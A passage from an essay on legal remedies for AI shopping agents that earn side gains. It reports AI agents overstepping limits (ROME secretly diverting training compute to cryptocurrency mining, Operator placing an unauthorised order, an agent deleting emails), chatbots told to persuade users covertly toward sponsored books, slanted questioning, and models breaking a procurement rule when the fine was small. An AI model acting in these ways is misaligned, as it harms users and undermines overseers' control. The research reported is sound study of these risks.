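A recommendation makes money for a provider only if the user follows it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested whether users do so in two experiments with 2,012 people in the United States who regularly read eBooks. They preregistered both experiments, recording their plans and predictions in advance. Each participant browsed a catalogue of about 5,500 Kindle books and chose one to receive after the study.

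The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others used a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, among them Claude Opus 4.5. There were five conditions:

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in detecting promoted books | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
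|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points (not significant) |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade users to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

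Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference on its own to the share of people who chose a sponsored book, but telling the chatbot to persuade people nearly tripled it. The warning and labels lowered that share by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that labels would work better.

The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. They measured accuracy as the share of the named books that were sponsored, and participants who had noticed nothing scored zero. Under open persuasion without labels, only 22.3% of participants noticed any bias, but those who did usually identified the favoured books correctly. Telling the chatbot to hide its aim made it less persuasive but much harder to detect.

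The chatbots praised the sponsored books. They were far more likely to add caveats or warnings when describing unsponsored books, and they often described those books flatly. They rarely made outright false claims. Conversations with more of these caveats and flat descriptions were more likely to end with the choice of a sponsored book. This doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices, because the researchers didn't control when the models used them.

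The five models in the book experiment did not differ significantly in how well they persuaded people. This is surprising because some models in the flight experiment favoured sponsors far more than others. Both experiments included Claude Opus 4.5. The results probably differ because the flight prompts only encouraged the models to favour sponsors, while the book prompts told them to persuade, and some models may follow direct instructions but not encouragement.

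Salvi and colleagues tested whether people valued the books they had chosen by letting them swap their book for $1 in cash. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept the book, with no significant difference between the five conditions. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. In all four chatbot conditions, a few more people took the cash, but most of those who had kept their book still wanted it. The researchers concluded that the chatbots had convinced people, and had not just pushed them into choices they didn't care about.

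This doesn't show that the steering was harmless. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) points out that selecting a product isn't the same as benefiting from it. The $1 test is also blunt. About two-thirds of participants preferred the dollar, even though the average book in the catalogue cost $7.40, so most people did not value their choice highly in any condition. Nobody spent their own money, and the experiment couldn't show which book a person would have chosen without the persuasion. The $25 loss in case 1 is easy to calculate because the two items are identical, but there is no equivalent figure for the books.

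The researchers discovered only after collecting all the data that they could not deliver the eBooks, so the problem didn't affect the results. They paid participants the retail price instead. A more important limit is that the study covered one shopping session for one cheap product. Choosing the sponsored books at random may also have made the persuasion look weaker than it would be in practice, since a real advertiser could match books to readers.

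### Steering that nobody ordered

In all three studies, the researchers instructed the models to favour sponsors. The results give good evidence that a provider could bring about case 1, but little evidence about case 3 (untaught steering).

No experiment described here shows a model favouring a paying seller without such an instruction. The closest research tests whether models favour themselves or their developers. In one test from *Value Leakage* (2026), researchers showed models a social media post about the prospects for human-level AI and asked how likely the current approach was to achieve it by 2035. Claude Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3% higher when the post tagged its developer, Anthropic. GPT-5.5 did not favour OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimate was about 4% lower when the post tagged Google. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports a stronger bias toward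 whichever option a model associated with itself, and an attempt to correct it had almost no effect. Neither paper shows that a developer would earn anything from these biases.

An agent could also learn to favour paying sellers, without anyone asking it to, if its provider trained it by rewarding recommendations that made money. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) warns that little prevents companies from optimising models for sales.

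It is uncertain how strong the effect would be. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers trained customer-service agents to favour either the business or honesty. One model, Qwen3.5-27B, had a deception rate of 21% before this training. The rate rose to between 23% and 25% after training that favoured the business, and fell to 17% or 18% after training that favoured honesty. The samples were too small to confirm the effect, so the researchers treated these changes only as a sign of its direction. The agents lied about things like refunds and did not choose between sellers, so even a clear result would be only indirect evidence about case 3.

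### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Case 4 (idle computers) has a closer parallel. A research team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training an agent called ROME by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks repeatedly and its developers reward success. The team's paper, *Let It Flow* (2025), reports that a firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers early one morning. Some of it looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

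The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in the network settings. But the alerts recurred over several training runs and coincided with the agent using tools and running code. According to the logs, the agent had started the actions that led to the traffic behind the alerts. It had diverted some of its training processors to cryptocurrency mining and made an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had not been told to do either, and neither was necessary to complete its tasks.

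The mining incident is good evidence that an agent can use its principal's resources for another purpose without being told to, but much weaker evidence of a side gain. Mining makes money only if it succeeds and the proceeds reach a digital wallet that somebody controls. The team's account gives no figure for earnings and doesn't identify a wallet or its owner. If the mining earned nothing, there was no profit to hand over; otherwise, the obvious person to pursue would be whoever controlled the wallet.

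The incident also differs from case 4 in ways that matter for a claim. The computers were not idle, and the team says the mining took computing power away from training and raised its costs, so the principal suffered a loss and could seek compensation. The principal was also the developer, since the agent was still in training and had no outside user.

Axios's *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* called the mining a "side hustle", which suggests the agent was earning an income. The team had not claimed this. The team and Alibaba did not immediately respond to Axios's requests for comment. The article also mentions an agent built by engineer Dan Botero that decided without prompting to look for a job, but it doesn't report that the agent earned any money.

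### The search for cases in ordinary use

There appears to be no documented case of an AI agent in ordinary use keeping earnings made with a user's resources, or of a provider secretly taking a commission for steering its agent's users.

The largest relevant collection may be *Documented AI Agent Incidents* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It lists 44 incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, and scores each by how far the agent went beyond its task and how much it deceived people. The collection's summary doesn't mention any agent keeping earnings. Eighteen of the incidents come from METR's own tests. Most of the others come from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, so the collection depends heavily on what developers notice and choose to report. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

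Other collections mostly record losses without a matching gain. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028*, a user asked OpenAI's Operator agent to compare grocery prices, and it reportedly placed a $31.43 order without permission. The user paid for the order, but nothing in the entry suggests that OpenAI took a share. A round-up by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, includes an agent that deleted a Meta researcher's emails and an outage at Amazon's cloud business that a newspaper blamed on an AI coding assistant.

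These collections would be more likely to include something like case 4 than case 1 or 2. An agent that misuses computers leaves traces in logs and bills, and its provider has a reason to investigate. A commission may appear only in a contract between the provider and a seller, and Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that no US rule specifically requires providers to disclose such conflicts of interest. Researchers have begun to build tests for commission steering, such as *TourMart* (2026) for AI travel agents. *AgentDecept* (2026) includes tasks that check whether an agent follows a user's instructions when doing so would hurt a sponsored product.

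## Does it matter whether the agent, or its maker, meant to profit?

Researchers asked the models in the flight and book experiments to favour sponsors, but nobody asked ROME to mine cryptocurrency. Most people would blame a provider more for steering it ordered than for something its agent did unprompted. The profit rule has never depended on blame, but judges developed it for people, who usually know when they are making a profit. It is less clear what "meaning to profit" would involve for an AI agent.

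### Four things that people call intent

The clearest evidence of intent is an instruction to the agent. In case 1 (paid steering), the provider told its agent to favour the seller who pays, and a copy of the system prompt would prove it.

A provider may instead know that its training rewards revenue. Suppose it scores each practice purchase by how much money the provider makes from it. The agent may learn to prefer sellers that pay the provider, even though the training never mentions a particular seller. *Moloch's Bargain* reports a related effect. Researchers trained two small models on the sales pitches that simulated customers preferred, and told the models to stay truthful. With the simpler of two training methods, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product still rose from 0.91% to 1.43% in one model and from 2.28% to 2.41% in the other. The increases are small, but a provider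 that has read about them can't claim it was unaware of the risk.

The model itself may have acquired a goal, in the sense that something it learned keeps pushing its choices towards one outcome even when circumstances change. For example, if the paying seller's website went down, an agent with such a goal might wait for it to come back rather than buy elsewhere.

There may also be no aim to profit. The agent might buy from whichever website loads first, and the provider would still receive $40 if that site happened to belong to the seller who pays commissions.

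In case 2 (harmless commission), the provider meant to be paid, but neither it nor the agent aimed to change what the user bought. Case 3 (untaught steering) involved no instruction but could have involved any of the other three. In case 4 (idle computers), the provider gave no instruction and knew of no reward for earning money. The agent may have had a goal of making money, or it may have learned to accept any task it was offered.

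### The argument for ignoring intent

It is hard to establish what an agent is aiming at. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) gives an example from pricing software. Researchers trained some agents against a rival that copied their last price and others against one that cheated by undercutting them. When each agent played against a copy of itself, both kinds earned the same profits. But only agents trained against the cheating rival learned to punish a price cut, and they did so in just four of nine training runs. Nobody could have distinguished the agents by their prices, so the researchers had to test how each would respond to a price cut, which never happened in ordinary play.

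Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, are more hopeful about inferring aims from behaviour. They told an agent to build a small web server with a login, then sabotaged its work with missing software, file permission errors and corrupted settings. In 50 trials the agent never switched to a different task. It rarely repeated a failed command, and usually tried another approach. Courts infer a person's purpose from this sort of persistence, and Gervais and Nay think they could do the same with software. However, Gervais and Nay had given the agent its goal. In case 3 a court would have to infer a goal that nobody had given the agent, using purchases that might look much the same if the agent only preferred fast websites.

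A rule that required fault would also reward providers for not testing their agents. Suppose one provider regularly tests its agent with pairs of identical items and finds that it favours sellers who pay the provider commission, while a competitor with the same problem never tests. If courts took profits only from providers who knew, the careful provider would lose its commissions and the competitor would keep them. Courts can treat someone who deliberately ignores the obvious as if they knew, but a preference that appears only under testing isn't obvious.

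Finally, the profit rule has never required wrongful intent. In *Rukhadze*, Lord Briggs explained in the UK Supreme Court that a fiduciary may make a profit without breaching any duty, for example through an authorised use of trust property, and must still pay it over. The only wrong in such a case is keeping the money. It would then matter that the provider has the $40, not why an agent chose the $450 item.

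This last argument proves less than it seems to, because the defendants in the old cases, though honest, intended the transactions that made the profit. The directors in *Regal* chose to buy their shares, the trustee in *Keech* signed the new lease, and Boardman spent months taking over a company. The cases therefore settle that good motives don't excuse a deliberate profit, but not what should happen when nobody chose the transaction, because that hardly ever happened before software began to make transactions by itself.

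### Risky agents without intentions

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) believe that present AI systems don't have intentions as humans do. If liability required an intention, people could escape it by handing the work to software. They propose two remedies that courts already use for people and companies. A court can presume that an AI system intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. Or it can ignore intention and measure conduct against an outside standard, as it does when it asks whether a driver took reasonable care.

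Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes considers a defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v Colorado*, the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who made threats online understood that the messages were threatening. Without that requirement, people would avoid saying lawful things for fear of a mistaken conviction. Ayres and Balkin argue that software has no claim to the same leniency, because it has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

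Their standard varies with the job. A company that uses AI to do a fiduciary's work owes the highest care, and in general nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a person with a program. In case 3, if a buying service would have to hand over a commission that its human shopper earned by choosing the more expensive item, it shouldn't keep the commission just because software did the shopping.

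Gervais and Nay object that Ayres and Balkin are too quick to deny that AI can have intentions in the legal sense. They argue that the law has never needed to find an actual mental state. In *Lucy v Zehmer* (1954), a man said he was joking when he signed an agreement to sell his farm, but a Virginia court held him to what his words and conduct had conveyed. Courts also convict companies, which have no minds. But the two sides are close in practice, since Ayres and Balkin would let courts ascribe intentions to AI and both sides would trace responsibility back to people.

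Marks objects, more practically, that Ayres and Balkin assume an answer to the question of when AI is doing a fiduciary's work. The outcome of a case about a shopping agent depends on that answer.

Their argument about liberty is also incomplete. Software has no liberty, but they insist that the real parties are always the people and companies behind it, and liability can deter those people from doing useful things. A company that faced heavy liability for unpredictable preferences might not offer a shopping agent at all. This worry is weaker for an account of profits, which takes only what the company gained on the side, but it still applies.

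More importantly, their theory is about harm. They want AI companies to bear the costs of the risks they create, but nobody was harmed in case 2. The agent bought the best item at the best price, so it met even the highest standard of care. Ayres and Balkin give a good reason why a provider shouldn't be able to plead that its software intended nothing, but the reason for taking away a profit that hurt nobody has to come from loyalty or ownership.

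### The programmer's state of mind

The Singapore Court of Appeal's decision in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) shows what can happen when a legal rule does depend on knowledge and two computers make the deal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an automated program. In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update one of its own programs, which could then no longer read prices from other exchanges. Few orders remained on the exchange. Quoine's system calculated that two customers might be unable to repay their loans, and automatically bought the cryptocurrency ether for them at the best price available.

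That price was B2C2's offer of about 10 bitcoin per ether, roughly 250 times the market price of around 0.04. In 13 trades, the customers paid B2C2 about 3,092 bitcoin for ether worth about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

A court may undo a contract if one side knew that the other was making a fundamental mistake. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until the morning after. Four of the five judges therefore considered the state of mind of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written almost all of the software. They asked whether he had set the price knowing, or with reason to know, that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to exploit that mistake. They would also have considered anything he learned after writing the program but before the trades.

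They accepted Boonen's explanation. His program needed a price to work from even when other traders had placed no orders, and he chose an extreme one largely to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. He had not thought in any detail about how a trade might occur at that price. The contracts stood, and B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

*Quoine* is relevant here because it shows how a rule based on what the software's maker knew can work in practice. The case did not concern the profit rule, since B2C2 owed the two customers no loyalty and a trader may usually keep a good bargain.

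The majority limited its test to deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. The trial judge had said that the law would need to develop, particularly for AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own". The difficulty with a trained model is understanding why it behaves as it does, and that remains even if an engineer sets it to give the same answer every time. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin and typed it in, so he could be asked why. The preference in case 3 came from training, which adjusted a vast number of numerical settings, and perhaps no engineer can say what it is for.

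A court could adapt the test by asking what the developer knew, or should have known, about the training. The test would then cover a developer that rewarded revenue and could foresee that this might lead to steering. Because the majority also counted later knowledge, it would cover a provider that learned of the steering from complaints and left the agent running. It would not cover a provider whose agent picked up the preference by accident. The test also works badly when one company trains the model and another deploys it, because the deployer may have the $40 while any knowledge of the training lies with the developer.

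Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, thought his colleagues should instead have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. B2C2 had in effect answered that question at 6.15 the next morning, when it emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Mance wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them don't agree to be bound by every malfunction. In his view, refusing to return the benefit of an obvious mistake can be as bad as helping to cause it.

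Mance's approach suits a trained model better because it doesn't require anyone to have foreseen anything. An honest buying agent who discovered that they had paid $450 for a $425 item, and that their firm had received $40 from the seller, would see at once that something had gone wrong. The approach also resembles Lord Briggs's view that the wrong lies in keeping the money. But Mance was dissenting, and his test relies on an error that anyone would recognise, whereas the purchase in case 2 went as it should.

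### Who responds to an order to pay?

Lord Briggs said that the profit rule exists because of "human frailty in the face of temptation". The agent in case 3 never receives the $40, and money probably does not tempt it. Deterrence can justify the rule for AI agents only if an order to hand over the profit changes the provider's behaviour, the training or the model.

The provider in case 1 would have little reason to order the steering if the strict rule made it give the commission to the user. The rule has a weaker effect in case 3. A provider that expects to hand over every such payment gains nothing by staying unaware of the preference or leaving it in place. But all it gains by paying engineers to find and remove the preference is avoiding complaints and claims for compensation.

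The duty affects an agent's training only if the provider builds it in. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests that developers could sanction an agent by subtracting a penalty from its reward during training, or by cutting off its access to tools or other agents once it is deployed. Penalising side gains in training could be fairly simple. If a provider rewards its agent according to net income, choosing the paying seller in case 3 adds $40 to the score. When the provider records that $40 as money it owes to the user, the choice adds nothing, and this part of the training no longer teaches the agent to make it. The adjustment wouldn't help if the preference came from somewhere else, such as the values that led one agent in an earlier example to favour a seller opposed to animal cruelty.

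Tests of whether finished models respond to penalties have given odd results. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had 12 models act as a company's purchasing assistant. A regulation required environmentally certified suppliers, the cheapest of which charged $5,200. An uncertified supplier charged $2,800. When the researchers stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed it. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it obeyed only 34% of the time, but with a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, it always obeyed again. Five of the models always obeyed both when no fine was mentioned and when the fine was small.

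Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a well-known study of daycare centres, in which parents picked up their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. The small fine also resembles an account of profits, because it equalled what the company saved by breaking the rule and the company would pay it only if caught. Telling an agent that its provider must return side gains if a user discovers them could therefore make some models more willing to take them, though the experiment didn't test that. It ran each combination at most 25 times per model, so the individual percentages are rough, but the fall from 100% to 34% is too large to be due to chance.

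The models were not acting out of fear, either, since the company would have paid the fine. The assistant had instructions to watch costs, and Gemini was calculating them on its employer's behalf.

Other experiments give mixed results. In *Law in Silico* (2025), simulated citizens committed many more offences when their instructions said that people rarely got into trouble. But the models were playing people, and may have been reproducing what they had learned about human crime. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) placed small models in a game where players contribute to a shared pot and can pay to punish one another. The option to punish helps people keep cooperating, but it slightly reduced what the models contributed. At several model sizes, generous players were punished more than selfish ones.

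A court's order affects a deployed model only if somebody puts it into the model's instructions or training, and even then its effect depends on the model. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose in *Law-Following AI* that agents be designed to obey the law. Like the loyalty training that Desai and Riedl favour, this might prevent side gains, but it would not give the user a claim to gains already made.

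### When the provider didn't know

The provider in case 3 can make a respectable argument. It didn't choose the more expensive item, didn't know that its agent would, and may have had no practical way to find out. If it was careless, the user can recover the $25 loss. Taking the other $15 can't improve decisions that the provider never made, and the cases on honest fiduciaries all concern people who made their decisions deliberately.

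The user can answer that the provider did choose to accept money from sellers while acting for buyers, and could have refused or asked for consent. The piano dealer who received $500 in thanks hadn't planned for it either, and would still have to pay it over. The provider also trains or selects the agent and keeps the records, so it is far better placed than the user to discover a bias. If it paid only the $25, it would be $15 better off because its agent had served the user badly.

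The user has the stronger argument, provided that the provider undertook to act for users. The provider knew it was taking commissions, even though it didn't know how it had earned this one. Its position is close enough to that of the directors in *Regal*, who also meant no harm by a payment they had arranged to receive.

### When no human has the money

Case 4 is different because the provider made no comparable decision. It expected no payment, so the threat of losing one gives it little reason to change its plans. Taking the money from the agent's account won't change the agent's behavior unless somebody retrains it.

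The ownership theory covers case 4 more easily, because the strangers paid for the use of the user's machines. The user's claim is the same whether the agent wanted money, was following instructions hidden in a web page or had no aim at all. The user needs only a way to trace the $30 to the machines.

The user was paying for the agent's work as well as for the computers, so the provider can't justify keeping part of the $30 by saying that its model did the skilled work. A better objection is that the user only rents the computers. If the rental terms forbid using them for other people's jobs, the company that owns them may have a complaint against the user, but that would give neither the provider nor the agent a reason to keep the money.

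Ownership doesn't solve the problem of enforcement. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes a paper in which Shruti Rajagopalan points out that the law has recognised nonhuman legal persons for two thousand years, from Roman associations to Hindu idols and rivers. It has always relied on human officeholders whom a court can find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent sometimes has no such person. A constructive trust also needs a trustee, so the user still depends on whoever runs the account.

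Attributing the agent's conduct to a human being could even hurt the user. Gervais and Nay would generally attribute what an AI system does to its principal, which makes sense when a company uses software to deal with the public, but in case 4 the principal is the user. If the overnight jobs were illegal or went wrong, the strangers' lawyers might argue that the user had taken on those jobs. In a claim between the user and the provider, the agent's conduct would have to be attributed to the provider instead.

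### Where intent still counts

Judges have discretion over the equitable allowance, so they can consider how the provider behaved. Good faith plainly helped Boardman, but bad faith doesn't rule out an allowance, since the three men in *Rukhadze* kept a quarter of their profit.

Intent matters more when a court punishes the wrongdoer as well as taking the gain. According to Gervais and Nay, American courts award punitive damages for intentional wrongs partly because such wrongs signal more dangerous conduct. Ayres and Balkin note that a person can infringe copyright without meaning to, but that a US court can award up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful. It would suit side gains to make intent matter only for the penalty in the same way. The providers in cases 1 and 3 would each hand over $40, and only the one that ordered the steering would risk paying more.

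Companies that owe the user no duty of their own are another exception. If a deployer takes the commission and a separate developer trained the model to favour sellers who pay, the developer would be liable under English law for assisting the deployer's breach only if it acted dishonestly. As Mance explained in *Quoine*, a court first finds out what the helper actually knew, then judges its conduct by ordinary standards of honesty. A developer that built the preference at the deployer's request would be much more likely to be liable than one that never noticed it.

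Criminal law depends most heavily on a person's state of mind. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have drawn, grades offences by purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A provider that ordered paid steering while telling users that its agent looked for the lowest price could be charged with fraud. In case 4 there is nobody to charge, at least the first time. But Gervais and Nay see a limited role for recklessness offences in the decision to deploy a system. A provider that learned its agents were selling time on customers' computers, and kept supplying them unchanged, could not claim that the next $30 was unforeseen.

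## What happens when the gain is hard to detect?

A court can make a provider hand over a side gain only if somebody discovers the gain and makes a claim. In case 1 (paid steering), the user paid less than the $500 limit and has no obvious reason to suspect that the seller paid the provider $40. If users don't discover most payments like this one, providers will still have most of the temptation to take them, despite the profit rule.

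### Why keeping quiet still pays

Suppose a provider makes an undisclosed gain G and has a probability p of having to hand it over. If a court takes back only G, the provider keeps (1 − p)G on average. With a gain of $40 and a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, that is $36. To remove the incentive to take such gains, the court would have to order a larger payment, F, so that the average payment, pF, equals G. F is therefore G/p, or $400 in this example.

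Economists call this the multiplier principle. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, finds early versions of it in Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, and credits its modern prominence to Gary Becker's 1968 article on the economics of crime. The usual version multiplies the victim's loss. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts seeking to deter harm should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, a wrongdoer has a significant chance of escaping liability.

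Multiplying the loss would not be enough in case 1. The user lost $25, so the award would be $250. That would cost the provider $25 on average, leaving it $15 better off for steering. In case 2 (harmless commission), the loss is zero, so any multiple of it is also zero.

Kelly (2022), in *On Disgorgement and Punitive Damages in Trust Law*, therefore multiplies the gain as well and calls this "punitive disgorgement". In Kelly's example, a trustee can make $120 from a breach and has a 20% chance of having to give it up. Ordinary disgorgement costs him $24 on average, so the breach is still profitable. Multiplying the gain by five increases what he owes if caught to $600, of which $480 is punitive. The beneficiary could choose between the multiplied gain and the multiplied loss.

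The formula needs a value for p, and nobody has one for AI agents. Kelly found no reliable figure for trustees either, but mentions a study suggesting that about 30% of frauds are detected. At that rate, the payment in case 1 would be $133.

### Is a $400 payment still restitution?

If a court orders payment of $400 for a $40 commission, $360 of that did not come from this user's purchase. Courts of equity traditionally refused to punish. Some American courts now award punitive damages against fiduciaries, but according to Kelly they do so for "egregious" breaches.

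Supporters of the multiplier reply that the $360 covers nine other commissions that the provider kept, so over many purchases the provider pays back only what it gained. Calandrillo (2012) argues that punitive damages therefore shouldn't depend on bad intent, since the award makes up for the times the defendant escaped, whether by design or by luck. Kelly would likewise set the multiplier by how hard the breach was to detect, so it would apply to a routine breach that nobody notices but not to a shocking one that everyone can see.

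The reply works well for a provider with thousands of similar sales, but less well for the user who collects the money, because the $360 comes from purchases by nine other people, who get nothing. If each of them owns the commission on their own purchase, the tenth user has no claim to the $360. Deterrence is the only usual reason for the profit rule that supports the larger payment.

Craswell's main objection is that the multiplier is rarely necessary. Suppose a factory has a 1% risk of a leak that would do $6 million of damage, and could change its process so that the leak would do only $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society. If the factory has a 25% chance of having to pay for a leak of either size, the change saves it only $2,500, which is the problem the multiplier is meant to solve. But smaller leaks may be harder to trace. If the chance of having to pay fell to 10% for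 the smaller leak, the factory would save the full $10,000 without a multiplier.

This objection is weaker for commissions. The factory can't eliminate its risk, so the penalty has to be the right size. A provider can avoid liability by refusing commissions or getting informed consent, and Craswell accepts that under such a rule the penalty only has to be large enough to deter violations. A court that guessed p too low and ordered $800 would do little harm to providers that follow the rule. Case 4 (idle computers) is more like the leak, because the provider can't be sure of preventing it.

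A multiplier has other practical problems. A small company may be unable to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell warn that punitive damages against corporations often fall on shareholders and customers instead of the employees responsible, and here the customers are the people the rule protects. Users might also try to become victims in order to collect, by shopping through an agent known to steer in the hope of winning $400. Kelly thinks this is unlikely with trusts because beneficiaries rarely choose their trustee, but users do choose their agents. Kelly's partial answer is to reduce the multiplier as detection becomes more likely.

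### A million claims for $40

A provider loses its gain only if a user notices it, sues and wins. If one user in ten noticed, and one in a hundred of those sued successfully, p would be 0.001 and the formula would set the payment for a $40 commission at $40,000, which a court is unlikely to order.

Few people would sue for $40. The American judge Richard Posner wrote that "only a lunatic or a fanatic sues for $30", a line quoted by Klerman in a *University of Chicago Law Review* article on Posner's class-action decisions. The case, *Carnegie v. Household International, Inc.*, concerned loans that a bank had made against customers' expected tax refunds. According to Feldman, the claimants sued on behalf of 17 million borrowers seeking $15 to $30 each. Together those claims totaled $255 million to $510 million. Similarly, a provider that took $40 on each of a million purchases would have $40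 million at stake, but no single user would have a claim worth a lawyer's time.

A class action solves this by combining the claims, but American companies can often prevent one. In *AT&T Mobility v Concepcion* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that companies may enforce consumer contracts that ban class actions and require individual arbitration. Justice Breyer warned in dissent that people with small claims may abandon them if they can't join together. Justice Scalia answered for the majority that states can't require a procedure that conflicts with the federal arbitration statute, even if the procedure is desirable (ABA Journal, *The End of Consumer Class Actions*). A provider of shopping agents could put the same kind of ban in its terms of service.

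English judges have recently been more receptive to a group claim over commissions. In January 2024 the Court of Appeal allowed Commission Recovery, a company, to sue Marks & Clerk, a firm of patent and trade mark attorneys, on behalf of thousands of small businesses. Legal Futures' *CA allows representative action against IP law firm to go ahead* reports the allegation that the firm overcharged clients through a secret commission scheme with another company. Fountain Court Chambers, one of whose barristers worked on the claim, says Commission Recovery wants the firm to account for the commissions.

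CMS's *Commission Recovery Limited v Marks & Clerk LLP* explains that earlier attempts to win damages for a whole group by this route had failed. An account of profits suits a group better than compensation does, because it depends on what the firm received rather than what each client lost. A provider could still divide the group by arguing that some users knew about the commission and agreed to it.

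### Measuring a sales message

Even a well-funded group needs some way to tell whether an agent is steering. Sales figures can't show it. If a travel website's new assistant sells more holidays, it may have found people better holidays or talked them into worse ones. *TourMart*, published in May 2026, is a test that isolates the effect of the sales message. It works as follows:

1. A program generates a small market of hotels, airlines and travellers, and gives each traveller a budget and preferences.
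2. A language model plays the booking website, with instructions to maximise commission. It recommends a package to a traveller and writes a message selling it.
3. A template produces a plain message about the same package, giving the price, the commission rate and any extras.
4. A second model plays the traveller. It reads each message and rates how well the package seems to fit, how far it trusts the message, and how much risk and urgency it perceives.
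5. A fixed formula combines those ratings with what the package is worth to the traveller, less its price, and decides whether the traveller accepts.

The measure of steering is the difference in acceptance between the two messages. The traveller and the package are identical both times.

With the model Qwen-14B as the reader, travellers accepted 56.64% of packages after the sales message and 48.95% after the plain one, a gap of 7.69 percentage points over 143 pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 64.34% and 60.84%, a gap of 3.50 points, also over 143 pairs. Only five decisions changed in the Llama test, too few for statistical significance, but a larger run of 270 pairs showed a significant gap of 2.96 points.

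The test involved no real travellers, so its figures don't predict how many people a booking website would sway. It used only borderline packages, where a small push could change the choice, so the gap would be smaller across all bookings. The sales messages were often poor. An automatic check classed 55.9% of them as refusals or hedges, far above the test's limit of 20%. The plain messages were very bare, so the gap may partly reflect differences in length or detail.

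*TourMart* would miss the steering in case 1, which lies in the choice of seller, because the test takes the recommended package as given and compares two ways of describing it. To catch case 1, a tester could repeatedly give the agent the same two offers and switch which seller pays the commission. In case 3 (untaught steering), the agent might prefer a seller for some reason unrelated to the payment, so the tester would also have to check whether the agent keeps buying at the higher price after the switch.

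This kind of evidence matters more for compensation than for an account of profits, as the Qwen result shows. The simulated travellers accepted 81 packages after the sales message, and would have turned down 12 of them after the plain one. If they were real customers seeking compensation, a court would have to work out who accepted those 12 and what they lost. Under a strict duty to account, the provider would owe the commission on all 81.

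### Steering through questions

An agent can influence a choice before it recommends anything. Suppose one pair of headphones is more comfortable, a rival pair is better in some other way, and both have the same battery life. An agent that favours the first pair could ask the user whether comfort or battery life matters more. The user truthfully answers comfort, although the rival's advantage may matter more to them than either. The agent then recommends the comfortable pair, which is consistent with the user's answer.

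*Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, the September 2026 study that criticized the book experiment, tested this in 40 simulated cases. In each, one model asked a simulated shopper a single question, the shopper answered honestly, and a second model chose between two products without knowing which was sponsored. After neutral questions, the second model chose the sponsored product 40% of the time. This rate didn't change when the questioner was told that the platform would benefit from a sale but that it should stay helpful. It rose to 70% when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and omit the rival's. All 12 shoppers whose outcome changed were worse off.

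Another model then reviewed 20 of the cases in which the shopper had been asked slanted questions. It found that the recommendation fitted the shopper's answer in all 20, including five in which the shopper had done noticeably worse than necessary. An auditor who looked only at final recommendations would have found nothing wrong. When the model checked the questions themselves, it found that none covered the real trade-off.

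Reading the whole conversation helps, but it can't show what a shopper truly wanted. The researcher knew the shoppers' preferences only because he had assigned them. The experiment is also weak evidence of how often such steering happens, since every case followed one simple template and the harm appeared only when the questioner was explicitly told to cause it.

### Who could find the gain?

Users will struggle to detect the gain. In the book experiment, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed open persuasion, and noticing a bias does not prove that a seller paid for it. In case 4 the rental bill doesn't change, so the user would have to check how busy the machines had been overnight. Firewall alerts revealed ROME's mining, but an ordinary customer may never see such alerts.

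The seller that pays the $40 has little reason to tell anyone, especially if it could be liable too. A rival offering the item for $425 has a motive to complain but usually knows only that a customer went elsewhere.

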